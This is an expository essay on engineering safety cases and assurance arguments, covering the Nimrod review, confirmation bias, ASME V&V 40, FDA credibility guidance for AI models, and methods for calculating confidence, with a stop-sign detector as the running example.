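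The safety case was only one of seven factors that Haddon-Cave identified. The others included the aircraft's design, its age and a history of leaks that nobody took seriously enough. According to *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the Review, a team had warned in 1998 about low staffing and an ageing fleet. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, but the Ministry's own team was responsible for the last phase and had a chance to find the errors.

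Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard complaints similar to those about the Nimrod while investigating the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Confirmation bias

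Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, differs from deliberate gaming because a biased team can be honest and still write a misleading argument. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground, and she sets out the criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In testimony published in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she also describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

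Regulators may develop the same bias. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from this bias, which is a fair question but assumes that they do not.

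In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the list, Ladkin argues that "confirmation bias" properly means only that people who believe something and act as if it were true come to believe it more strongly for that reason alone. Even this narrower definition seems to fit the Nimrod, because each uneventful flight strengthened the belief that the aircraft was safe.

Leveson makes a weaker argument about results. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes the statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation, so comparing it with other industries cannot show what safety cases contributed.

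Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which engineers use to diagram safety arguments, may also contribute to confirmation bias. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for cars, refers to "some evidence" that it does, because the analyst sets out to show that the system is safe. The company also considers GSN poor at expressing doubt, and has traditionally prepared two arguments for its assurance cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation influences an argument's structure. This is a narrower question than whether the notation makes engineers overlook hazards, since two arguments with different structures can contain the same mistake.

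### Checks that could not have found the problem

Some safety work gives people confidence without good reason. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "probative blindness" and find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. One common form is a check that would have given the same result whether or not the system was safe.

Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that the stop-sign detector has a problem with fog. They test it on clear-day images and it passes. A detector with the problem would have passed just as easily, so the chance is still 50%, however many images they used. Now suppose they use foggy images, on which a sound detector passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 10%. After a pass, the chance of a problem is:

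0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10%

The assessment of the Nimrod's fire risk relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist, so the danger could look controlled whatever the condition of the pipes. A maturity assessment has the same weakness if the peer reviewer approves everything. A team can guard against this by writing down, before a test or review, which result would make it change the design.

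### Reform, and the evidence for it

In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and repeated the Review's advice that the Ministry should keep them but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. They should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The Review also recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks rather than from an assumption of safety.

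The Ministry acted on part of this advice. It set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) as an independent regulator in April 2010, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. The name "safety case" remained in use. The MAA acknowledges that safety cases were "all too often" just stores of evidence with no coherent argument to connect it. It commissioned research into the problem, which led to a report in 2016, seven years after the Review. Reform had not solved the problem by then, though safety cases may still have improved.

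The authority's manual also summarises a list of traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped develop GSN. One is the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after finishing the design. By then a redesign may cost too much, so they look for reasons why a known weakness is acceptable. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* likewise warns that safety cases written after the fact are prone to confirmation bias. If the stop-sign detector's team starts its argument before choosing a camera, it can still choose a better one if it doubts the detector will work in fog.

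Practitioners give similar advice. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people, including developers, safety analysts and two assessors from a US federal agency. Seven recommended starting early and updating the safety case often, and seven recommended a stronger analysis that involves more people, including external reviewers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for the value of safety cases was 3.86, both in communication and in framing how a team thinks about safety. Some worried that bias or a conflict of interest could lead manufacturers to leave out awkward subjects. Cheng and colleagues had invited 45 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in safety cases. The ratings are opinions about benefits and do not show that safety cases reduced accidents.

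Outsiders sometimes find problems that developers miss, as they did in the wildfire and CERN projects. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser too, so independence is not enough. The reviewer also has to compare the document with the real aircraft or car.

Actively searching for defeaters (recorded doubts) can counter confirmation bias, but the search can also become a target. If a carmaker rewards teams for the number of defeaters they resolve, the teams have a reason to write ones that are easy to resolve.

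Habli and colleagues develop safety case methods themselves, yet they conclude that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak" and warn of a "crisis of legitimacy". They describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They take the charge of confirmation bias seriously but reject the claim that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. They also note that a safety case costs money that could go to other safety work, so a useless one can do harm.

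Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would count the safety events that software caused over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but reduce such events for software that taxis an aircraft by itself. If this is right, safety cases should be most useful for unfamiliar systems such as the stop-sign detector. Companies are unlikely to pay for the same work several times, so Habli and colleagues consider case studies of real projects more practical.

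### What an outsider can detect

An outsider who sees only a list of maturity levels can't tell a careful study from a superficial one. A safety case reveals more because its writers must state their reasons. The table compares the maturity levels and the safety case for the stop-sign detector.

| What the team does | Outsider with only the levels | Outsider with the safety case and its evidence |
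|---|---|---|
| Never studies the effect of light | Sees a low level, if the assessor was honest | Has to notice that no claim covers light |
| Writes a thin report on light | Sees a higher level and no sign of the problem | Can read the report and question it |
| Makes a false statement about the car | Sees nothing | Can check the car |
| Limits a claim to thin fog | Sees nothing | Can compare the limit with the local weather |

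A skipped topic is easier to spot in a maturity scale, because the table has a place for every topic on the list. A safety case makes it easier to spot a bad reason or a false statement. Much of this difference disappears if outsiders also receive the evidence behind the maturity levels, because a report with little detail is equally easy to recognize in either format. Companies often keep their safety cases confidential, and outsiders then lose the safety case's advantage.

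False statements are also harder to find in a long safety case. Suppose a safety case contains 500 factual statements, ten of them false, and a reviewer has time to check 30 at random. The chance of finding at least one false statement is about 46%. Cutting 400 true but unnecessary statements would raise it to about 98%. Haddon-Cave suggests that military safety cases were often long because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give their reports a "thud factor". A reviewer with a long safety case can still improve the odds by starting with the statements that the safety argument depends on most. For the Nimrod, the fire suppression system would have been one of the first things to look for.

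## Can maturity levels and arguments be used together?

Maturity scales and safety cases make different problems easier to spot, so a team might want both. The medical device industry has a published standard that links them through risk. Engineers work out how much harm a wrong model could do, set the level of evidence the model needs on each topic, and then judge in writing whether it has enough. A team could also put a maturity profile inside a safety case, as grounds for trusting a test result.

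### ASME's V&V 40

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40 in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. The letters stand for verification and validation. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian and colleagues, 2019) explains that the standard does not tell engineers how to carry out their tests, but helps them decide how rigorous the tests must be. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe the process. In outline, with the stop-sign detector in place of a medical device, it runs as follows:

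1. Question of interest: the decision or concern that the model will help with. Will the car stop at stop signs?
2. Context of use: the specific role and scope of the model in answering the question, and the other evidence available. The detector looks for signs on city streets in daylight, and the car also has a map of stop signs.
3. Model influence: how much the model contributes compared with the other evidence. A car without a map depends more on its detector.
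4. Decision consequence: how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.
5. Model risk: the combination of influence and consequence, which the team reads from a grid.
6. Credibility goals: the level of evidence the model needs on each of a list of credibility factors. Higher risk calls for higher goals.
7. Adequacy: after the tests, a judgement of whether the model is credible enough for its context of use.

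Model risk therefore depends on how people use a model. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes two contexts of use for the same type of simulation. A wrong decision would have medium consequences in both, but the simulation's influence is high in one and medium in the other. The engineers did all the work to the standard required for the riskier use, since more rigorous work also satisfies the lower goals. They then set a separate limit for each use on how far the simulation's output could differ from the measurements.

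The table shows V&V 40's 13 factors, as listed in *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*. The last column gives the goals from *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model*, which concerns a simulation for choosing doses of new tuberculosis treatments.

| Group | Credibility factors in V&V 40 | Goal for the tuberculosis model |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Software quality assurance; numerical code verification | Low |
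| Calculation | Discretisation error (from dividing space and time into steps); solver error; user error | Medium, with partly different factors |
| Model | Form of the model; its inputs | Medium |
| Comparator (the real-world data) | Test samples; test conditions | Low |
| Assessment | Whether model and test had equivalent inputs; comparison of their outputs | Low |
| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities measured; relevance of the tests to the context of use | Medium |

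Setting goals by risk improves on Sandia's unwritten rule that every simulation should reach level 2 on PCMM. A team has to give a reason for each goal and can do less work where less is at stake. But the goals are only as good as the risk rating, and a developer who wants to save money has a reason to understate the model's influence.

The process also cannot reveal that the context of use was chosen wrongly. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around a hip implant. Its developers might show that it is credible for a stated range of bone densities and number of steps a year, but real patients might have weaker bones or walk more. A team could also meet every credibility goal for detecting stop signs at 30 metres without learning that wet roads require detection at 50 metres.

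### How the FDA adopted it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed guidance on simulations of medical devices in December 2021. According to Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022), the draft had nine steps and drew heavily on V&V 40. The final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers models built on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. It excludes standalone machine learning models (MedTech Intelligence, *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*).

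In January 2025 the agency proposed a similar approach for AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs and biological products. The draft, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
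5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

The FDA took the concepts in the first three steps from V&V 40. It encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before they start work, which lets the FDA challenge a rating that is too low.

In late July 2026, FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, so there was no final text to compare with the original. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* also describes it as pending. The agency's drug center had also made plans for a document on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Staff changes may slow the work. The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer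 both left in 2026, and Tala Fakhouri, a contact named in the 2025 draft, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI efforts (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). By November, FDA (2026) had begun replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order, so a final version may use different terms.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a comparable system for simulations of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. Viceconti and colleagues explain that EMA rates a simulation's "regulatory impact" as high, moderate or low, and that higher ratings bring stricter requirements. The rating depends on the danger to patients if the simulation misleads the regulator and on how heavily the regulator's decision relies on the simulation. These two factors correspond to decision consequence and model influence in V&V 40.

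The EMA and FDA worked together on ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, published in January 2026. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes them as principles that companies "can consider", which is much looser than a required level of evidence. Officials from both agencies said in June 2026 that international collaboration was influencing their AI policies, according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

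### When the model is the only basis for a decision

The FDA's draft includes two invented examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory results and other baseline information, and send the low-risk participants home. Drug B is an injectable drug in vials. An AI model checks an image of every vial for the right volume, and the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch.

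| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Other evidence for the decision | None | Measurements of a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High: a dangerous reaction at home | High: vials with the wrong volume, and possible medication errors |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The FDA may request minimal information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may request everything on its list, including the model's design, the origin of its data and labels, its training, and its results on independent test data. It also expects stricter limits on the high-risk model's errors. The examples end with the risk rating, so the FDA does not show what evidence either company would need.

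Some invented figures for Drug A illustrate the difference. Suppose the acceptable limit is one reaction per 1,000 participants sent home. If the model alone decides, the company must show that at most one in 1,000 of the people it calls low-risk would react. To do so with 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000 such people with no reactions among them. Now suppose everyone also has a blood test before going home, and the test catches 90% of the reactions the model fails to predict. Up to one in 100 of the people the model calls low-risk could then react, and about 300 people with no reactions would be enough to show this. The company would also need evidence for the 90% figure that comes from cases the model gets wrong, because the model and the blood test might miss the same unusual patients.

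If a model is not credible enough, the FDA suggests adding evidence of this kind. The company can also test the model more thoroughly, add training data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or try another type of model. If none of these works, it has to change or abandon the context of use.

The low influence rating for Drug B deserves more scrutiny than it gets in the draft. Suppose the model wrongly passes ten underfilled vials in a batch of 10,000, and the manufacturer measures 50 vials at random. The sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of the ten. The same sample would almost certainly reveal a machine that had underfilled the whole batch. The measurements therefore greatly reduce the model's influence for faults that affect a whole batch, but hardly reduce it for scattered ones.

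### What carries over to learned models

The question, context and risk do not depend on how a model works, so they apply to a learned component as easily as to a simulation. The evidence is harder to transfer. Viceconti and colleagues explain why by dividing a model's error into three parts:

true value − predicted value = α + ε + ν

α comes from uncertainty in the data used to build the model, ε from the incomplete knowledge behind its equations, and ν from solving those equations approximately. Verification aims to show that ν is small. If α averages out to zero over many experiments, the average error is roughly ε. Engineers then assume that ε stays small over a wide range of conditions and grows gradually beyond it. For example, a model that treats a metal part as perfectly elastic is accurate until the metal begins to yield, and then becomes steadily less accurate. This assumption lets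 engineers use tests in one set of conditions to support predictions in similar ones.

Viceconti and colleagues argue that machine learning models generally use no prior knowledge and solve no equations, so they have no ε or ν, and that nobody can assume the remaining errors average out to zero. They conclude that tests show only how a model did on the cases tried, and that such models are "never truly validated". This argument is too strong, because the choice of network is itself an assumption about the task, and converting the stop-sign detector to 8-bit numbers adds a numerical error. Simulations also depend on tests of a limited number of cases.

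Their point about similar conditions is more serious, because a detector's errors need not grow gradually as conditions change, and it may fail only when two conditions combine. This makes it hard for an assessor to judge how close the tests are to the intended use, which V&V 40's applicability factors require. For models only partly based on known mechanisms, Viceconti and colleagues advise engineers never to trust predictions outside the tested range and to test many points within it. That is sensible for the detector too, but that range is hard to define for images.

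RAPS quotes a related criticism from a comment on the FDA's draft guidance for simulations. According to the comment, a mechanistic model backed by tests is more robust evidence than tests alone, because purely data-driven evidence may reflect correlation without causation. For example, a detector might have learned to recognise typical street corners rather than its intended target.

In the AI draft, the FDA replaced V&V 40's factors with information suited to learned models, such as how the company kept its test data separate from its training data. Where a person works with the model, the FDA wants tests of the two together. It also recommends monitoring models that stay in use, because performance can change as inputs change, and repeating parts of the assessment after significant changes. The FDA kept V&V 40's risk assessment and final judgement but dropped the graded goals for individual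 factors, which resemble a maturity scale. Instead, the FDA says only that the evidence should be "commensurate" with the risk. This lets companies fit the evidence to very different models, but two companies with equally risky models could settle on quite different evidence.

### A maturity profile inside a safety case

A carmaker could keep the levels by using them to support a safety case. The following sketch for the stop-sign detector is illustrative and does not come from a published standard. In words, the argument might run:

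- Claim: on city streets in daylight, the detector finds at least 999 of every 1,000 stop signs by the time the car is 50 metres away.
- Evidence: in a test on photographs of 20,000 signs, the detector missed eight.
- Supporting claim: the test is good enough to rely on for this purpose. Evidence: a maturity profile of the test, with the documents behind each level.
- Supporting claim: the levels required in the profile are high enough for the model risk. Evidence: the analysis of influence and consequence.

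Eight misses in 20,000 give a 95% upper limit of about 0.07% on the miss rate, which is below the 0.1% in the claim. But this calculation assumes the test was sound and relevant. The profile shows how well the team has justified that assumption. It uses seven of V&V 40's factors, with invented levels from 0 to 3.

| Factor | Question about the test | Level required | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
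| Software quality assurance | Does the test program count misses correctly? | 2 | 3 |
| Test samples | Are there enough signs, and did people outside the development team choose them? | 3 | 3 |
| Test conditions | Do the photographs cover the important kinds of light and obstruction? | 3 | 2 |
| Equivalent inputs | Did the photographs go through the same camera and processing as in the car? | 2 | 2 |
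| Output comparison | How carefully did the team check the labels? | 3 | 3 |
| Relevance of the quantity measured | Does the test measure how early the car finds each sign? | 3 | 1 |
| Relevance to the context of use | Do the signs come from the streets where the car will drive? | 3 | 3 |

The profile has two shortfalls, and the team can record each as a defeater. These might be "unless the detector misses signs when the sun is low" and "unless most of the photographs were taken closer than 50 metres". The second could defeat the claim however high the other levels are, so averaging the levels would be misleading. The team could answer it by repeating the test on video from an approaching car.

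A reviewer with only a test report would have to think of asking about distance, but the profile has a row for it. The safety case requires the team to explain why a level is high enough. It also keeps the quality of the test separate from the result, so if the detector had missed 80 signs, the claim would fail even with level 3 in every row. However, the profile cannot show that 50 metres is the right distance, and if two assessors would give different levels, their disagreement also affects the safety case.

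### What a team could count twice

The same fact can easily appear in both parts of the argument. If outsiders chose the test photographs, that raises the maturity level for test samples, and the team may also cite it in AMLAS's stage 5 argument that the verification data are sufficient. A reviewer might then count one reason for confidence as two. If it turns out that a developer helped choose the photographs, both reasons fail.

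An assessor can also count the test result twice. Under V&V 40, as Viceconti and colleagues describe it, a model generally becomes more credible when its output agrees more closely with the test data. If an assessor raised the detector's level for output comparison because it missed only eight signs, that result would support the claim directly and also make the test look more trustworthy. The table's row for output comparison therefore covers only how carefully the team checked the labels. PCMM mostly avoids the problem because it leaves accuracy out of the validation level.

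The most dangerous case involves backup systems. In the earlier calculation, a map that lacks one stop sign in 100 reduced the number of signs needed to test the detector from about 30,000 to 300. If the team then argues that the map also lowers the detector's influence, and accepts a test on only 100 signs, the test can show only that the detector misses no more than about 3% of the signs the map lacks. The car might then miss three signs in 10,000, when the limit is one.

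A team can catch most of these mistakes by listing the claims that depend on each document or backup system and asking which would still be supported if the document were wrong or the backup failed. This list matters even more if the team wants to express its confidence as a number, because most simple formulas treat separate pieces of evidence as independent.

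## Can confidence in an argument be calculated?

A carmaker choosing between two detectors, each with a long safety case, cannot easily tell which case is stronger. If it could calculate how confident to be in each case's main claim, it could compare the cases as it compares scores. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, add that a team could use such a number to see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work.

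Confidence in a claim is different from any figure within the claim. If someone is 95% confident that a detector finds at least 999 of every 1,000 stop signs, the 95% describes the evidence for the claim rather than the detector. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to that of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20.

### Three ways to calculate it

A Bayesian network gives each claim a probability that depends on the claims supporting it. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their test photographs represent the city's streets. They think the main claim has a 98% chance of being true if the photographs are representative and a 50% chance if they are not. Their confidence in the main claim is then:

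0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932

Anyone calculating confidence in a claim with ten supporting claims would need a figure for each of the 1,024 combinations of true and false. In practice, people usually state how much each supporting claim matters, and software calculates the figures from that.

A single probability cannot distinguish a detector that nobody has tested from one that found exactly half the signs in a long series of tests, since both might get 50%. Dempster–Shafer theory and a related system called subjective logic use three figures instead: belief that a statement is true, disbelief (belief that it is false), and uncertainty. They always add up to 1. In subjective logic, engineers can calculate them from r observations in favour and s against:

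belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

If the detector finds 18 out of 18 signs, belief is 0.9 and uncertainty is 0.1. If it finds 1,800 out of 1,800, uncertainty falls to about 0.001.

Engineers can also express confidence in words. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) describes a small programming language with levels of confidence from "zero" to "certain". Each level covers a range of values, most with gradual edges, so a confidence of 0.7 counts fully as "high" and 0.55 only partly. For each step of the argument, engineers write a readable rule, such as "if either piece of evidence is low, the claim is low".

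### Three claims and a shared flaw

Suppose the stop-sign detector has passed its test, and the only remaining doubt is whether the test was relevant. The argument needs three supporting claims, and the engineers are 95% confident in each (all figures here are invented):

- The photographers stood at least 50 metres from each sign.
- They worked on the streets where the car will drive.
- None of their photographs played any part in training.

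If errors in the three claims are unrelated, the probability that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 85.7%. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, which gives 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 85%. The probability cannot be lower than this, however the claims are related.

But the evidence for all three claims comes from one log of the photographs. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the log is unreliable and all three claims are false. Each claim still has a 5% chance of being false overall, so its chance of being false when the log is reliable, q, must satisfy:

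0.04 + 0.96 × q = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.0104

The probability that all three claims are true is then 0.96 × (1 − 0.0104)³, or about 93%. This is higher than the result for unrelated errors because most of the doubt about each claim comes from the shared flaw.

The effect reverses when any one piece of support is enough. Suppose the team has run three separate tests, each of which would establish the main claim if it were sound. The engineers are 95% confident in each test, but all three use labels from the same company, and there is again a 4% chance that the company got them badly wrong.

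| What the argument needs | Errors unrelated | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims to be true | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| At least one of three tests to be sound | 99.99% | 96.0% |

In the second row, engineers who overlooked the shared labels would put the chance of failure at 1 in 8,000 when it was really 1 in 25. A Bayesian network can account for the shared labels if it includes the labelling company as a separate item, but someone has to notice the connection first.

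The 93% is also correct only if the engineers allowed for a bad log when they chose 95%. If they did not, the 95% applies only when the log is reliable, and their confidence in the argument should be 0.96 × 0.857, or about 82%.

### NASA's search for counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reviewed 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence, drawn from 15 papers they found through web searches, alerts and chains of references. Five methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one used weighted averages. They first tried to reproduce each method's published example. They then looked for a variation of the example that gave an implausible answer, keeping the original weights and rules where they could so that nobody could blame the result on misuse of the method.

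They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods. Two of the other three had no worked example to replicate, and the third had an unsuitable one. Bloomfield and Rushby later overstated this finding when they wrote that all 12 could give implausible results.

Ayoub and three colleagues proposed a method for rating how far evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. One counterexample to this method uses an argument that engineers have dealt with 21 hazards.

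| Evidence | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof, one for each of hazards 1 to 20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Analysis of the possible causes of hazard 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tests for hazard 21 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The method combines the two kinds of evidence for hazard 21 in a way that rewards agreement between them:

(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.815

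It then averages the 21 hazards with equal weights, which gives (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) ÷ 21, or about 0.801.

Now suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the proof for hazard 20, so it does not show what it was meant to show. Its sufficiency drops to 0.05, and the average becomes:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 21 ≈ 0.765

Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only about 0.10 with or without the mistake, so the method accepts both arguments, although nobody has shown that hazard 20 is under control. Six of the 12 methods let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence in this way.

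The result also depends on how the engineers count hazards. If they describe hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard with the same evidence, the average falls to (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 3, or 0.555. Graydon and Holloway give 0.079, apparently because they still divided by 21. The corrected drop is smaller, but relabelling the same dangers should not change the result this much.

Other methods failed differently. In one Bayesian network, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. A method by Cyra and Górski multiplies beliefs and errs in the opposite direction. It produced very low confidence in the whole system even when given high confidence or better that engineers had dealt with each of 20 hazards.

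Only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical evaluation. Cyra and Górski asked 31 students to judge small arguments. The students' answers differed from the formula's results by roughly one step on the rating scale, about as much as a student's own answers differed when repeating a judgement. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set up the formula. In the other evaluation, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that the method would make assessments more accurate, which shows only that they found it plausible.

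A counterexample does not show how often a method fails. Graydon and Holloway accept that one of these methods could still be accurate in most cases, but they want its proposers to demonstrate this before anyone relies on it to approve a critical system.

### Checking the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they try to judge whether an argument is logically sound and how much confidence it deserves at the same time. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check that the supporting claims, if true, would guarantee the claim above them, and that the evidence for them is strong enough. They calculate a probability only if the argument passes, either by multiplying the probabilities of the supporting claims or by adding up the doubts about them.

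This would deal with NASA's example, because the flawed proof would make the argument unsound before anyone calculated confidence in it. Multiplication alone would not have helped much, because if the sufficiency figures are treated as probabilities, even the argument without the mistake scores 0.8²⁰ × 0.815, which is less than 1%.

Multiplying the confidence in each item of an argument gives a lower result as the argument grows. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an argument in which 256 items, four levels down, support the main claim. With 99% confidence in each item, confidence in the main claim is below 10%. They therefore advise caution about the absolute numbers and use them mainly to compare options and find weak parts of an argument. They also let assessors adjust the result of any step by hand, for example when a well-established theory supports it. This may bring the number closer to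 expert judgement, but it also lets a team raise the number simply because it wants a higher one.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect any good estimate to lie between the results of their two methods. For the three claims about the photographs, that range is 85% to 85.7%, yet the right answer with the shared log was 93%. Their partial reply is that assessors of a sound argument judge each claim on the assumption that the others are true. If the first claim about the photographs is true, the log must be reliable, so the engineers should be about 99% confident in each of the other two, and 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 gives 93%. But assessors will get this right only if they know to judge the claims this way and not rate each one separately.

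Bloomfield and Rushby also show how a confidence figure could reduce the amount of testing. Let c be the confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, and f the chance that it fails on any one use if it does have them:

probability of failure = f × (1 − c)

If c is 0.9, the team can claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 by showing through testing that f is below 1 in 100. This reasoning makes sense for conventional software, which may contain no dangerous faults. But a stop-sign detector will almost certainly miss some signs, so c is close to zero and testing has to show that f itself is below about 1 in 1,000.

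### Clearer meanings, and updates from the road

Two engineers can read the same GSN diagram differently, because it may not show whether a claim needs all of its supporting claims or only one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by assigning a specific subjective logic operation to every connection. Engineers also state how strongly they would believe the conclusion if its support were true, and if it were false. In the worked example, belief in the main claim is only 0.86 even with perfect evidence, because the engineers put belief in each connection at 0.95.

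One supporting claim in this example has no evidence, but this does not lower the result because the engineers have marked it as an additional source for a point that another claim already supports. That is reasonable when both claims address the same hazard. If the unsupported claim concerned a separate hazard and someone chose the same operation by mistake, the calculation would hide the missing evidence, as in NASA's counterexample. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption of independence often fails for real evidence, for instance when several accuracy figures come from the same data set.

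In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use safety performance indicators to update confidence as a car drives. They tried this in a simulator with a learned detector for traffic cones. In its original test, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data. In the simulation, a monitor checks frames in groups of ten, and a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. A group with no violations raises belief slightly, while any violation brings an immediate penalty.

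Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from the standard Bayesian rule so that belief falls quickly after unfavourable evidence. That aim is sensible, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability. The starting figure of 0.956 is essentially the share of cones the detector found, not the probability that a claim about the detector is true. If the claim were that the detector finds 99% of cones, this test would be strong evidence against it, but belief in it would still be 0.956. The method also treats the groups of frames as independent, although neighbouring groups may show the same cones. It relies on the simulator's list of where every cone is, which a real car would not have.

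### What practitioners think, and how long it takes

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. All of them relied on reviews, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two had calculated confidence for a real system.

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of calculating confidence in an argument, and one had a positive opinion. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers used to trusting numbers might trust this one too. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident the system would not harm anyone, and then having to defend the 86%. Others doubted that experts could turn what they know into reliable figures. The participant with a positive opinion had found it useful to give experts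 a provisional figure and ask them to correct it.

The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and none of the 13 critics was known to have used such a method on a real system. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people avoid these methods than of how well the methods work.

Thirteen participants named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, by calculation or other means. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much work calculation would take for an argument with about 350 elements, 132 of them pieces of evidence.

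| Method | Decisions to make | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 hours |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 hours |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 735 | 26 hours |

These estimates come from a model, not from measured times. Diemert and Weber, who also created Certus, assume that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes, that each decision about how to combine claims takes 30 seconds, and that standard settings are enough for four steps out of five. Dempster–Shafer theory takes twice as long mainly because it needs two ratings for each piece of evidence, each assumed to take five minutes. If an engineer could read the evidence once and give both ratings in five minutes, the total would be about 15 hours.

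Even 26 hours is short compared with the 92 working days it took to write the safety case for CERN's protection system. If the estimates are roughly right, doubts about whether the number means anything are a better reason to avoid these methods than the time they take.

### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

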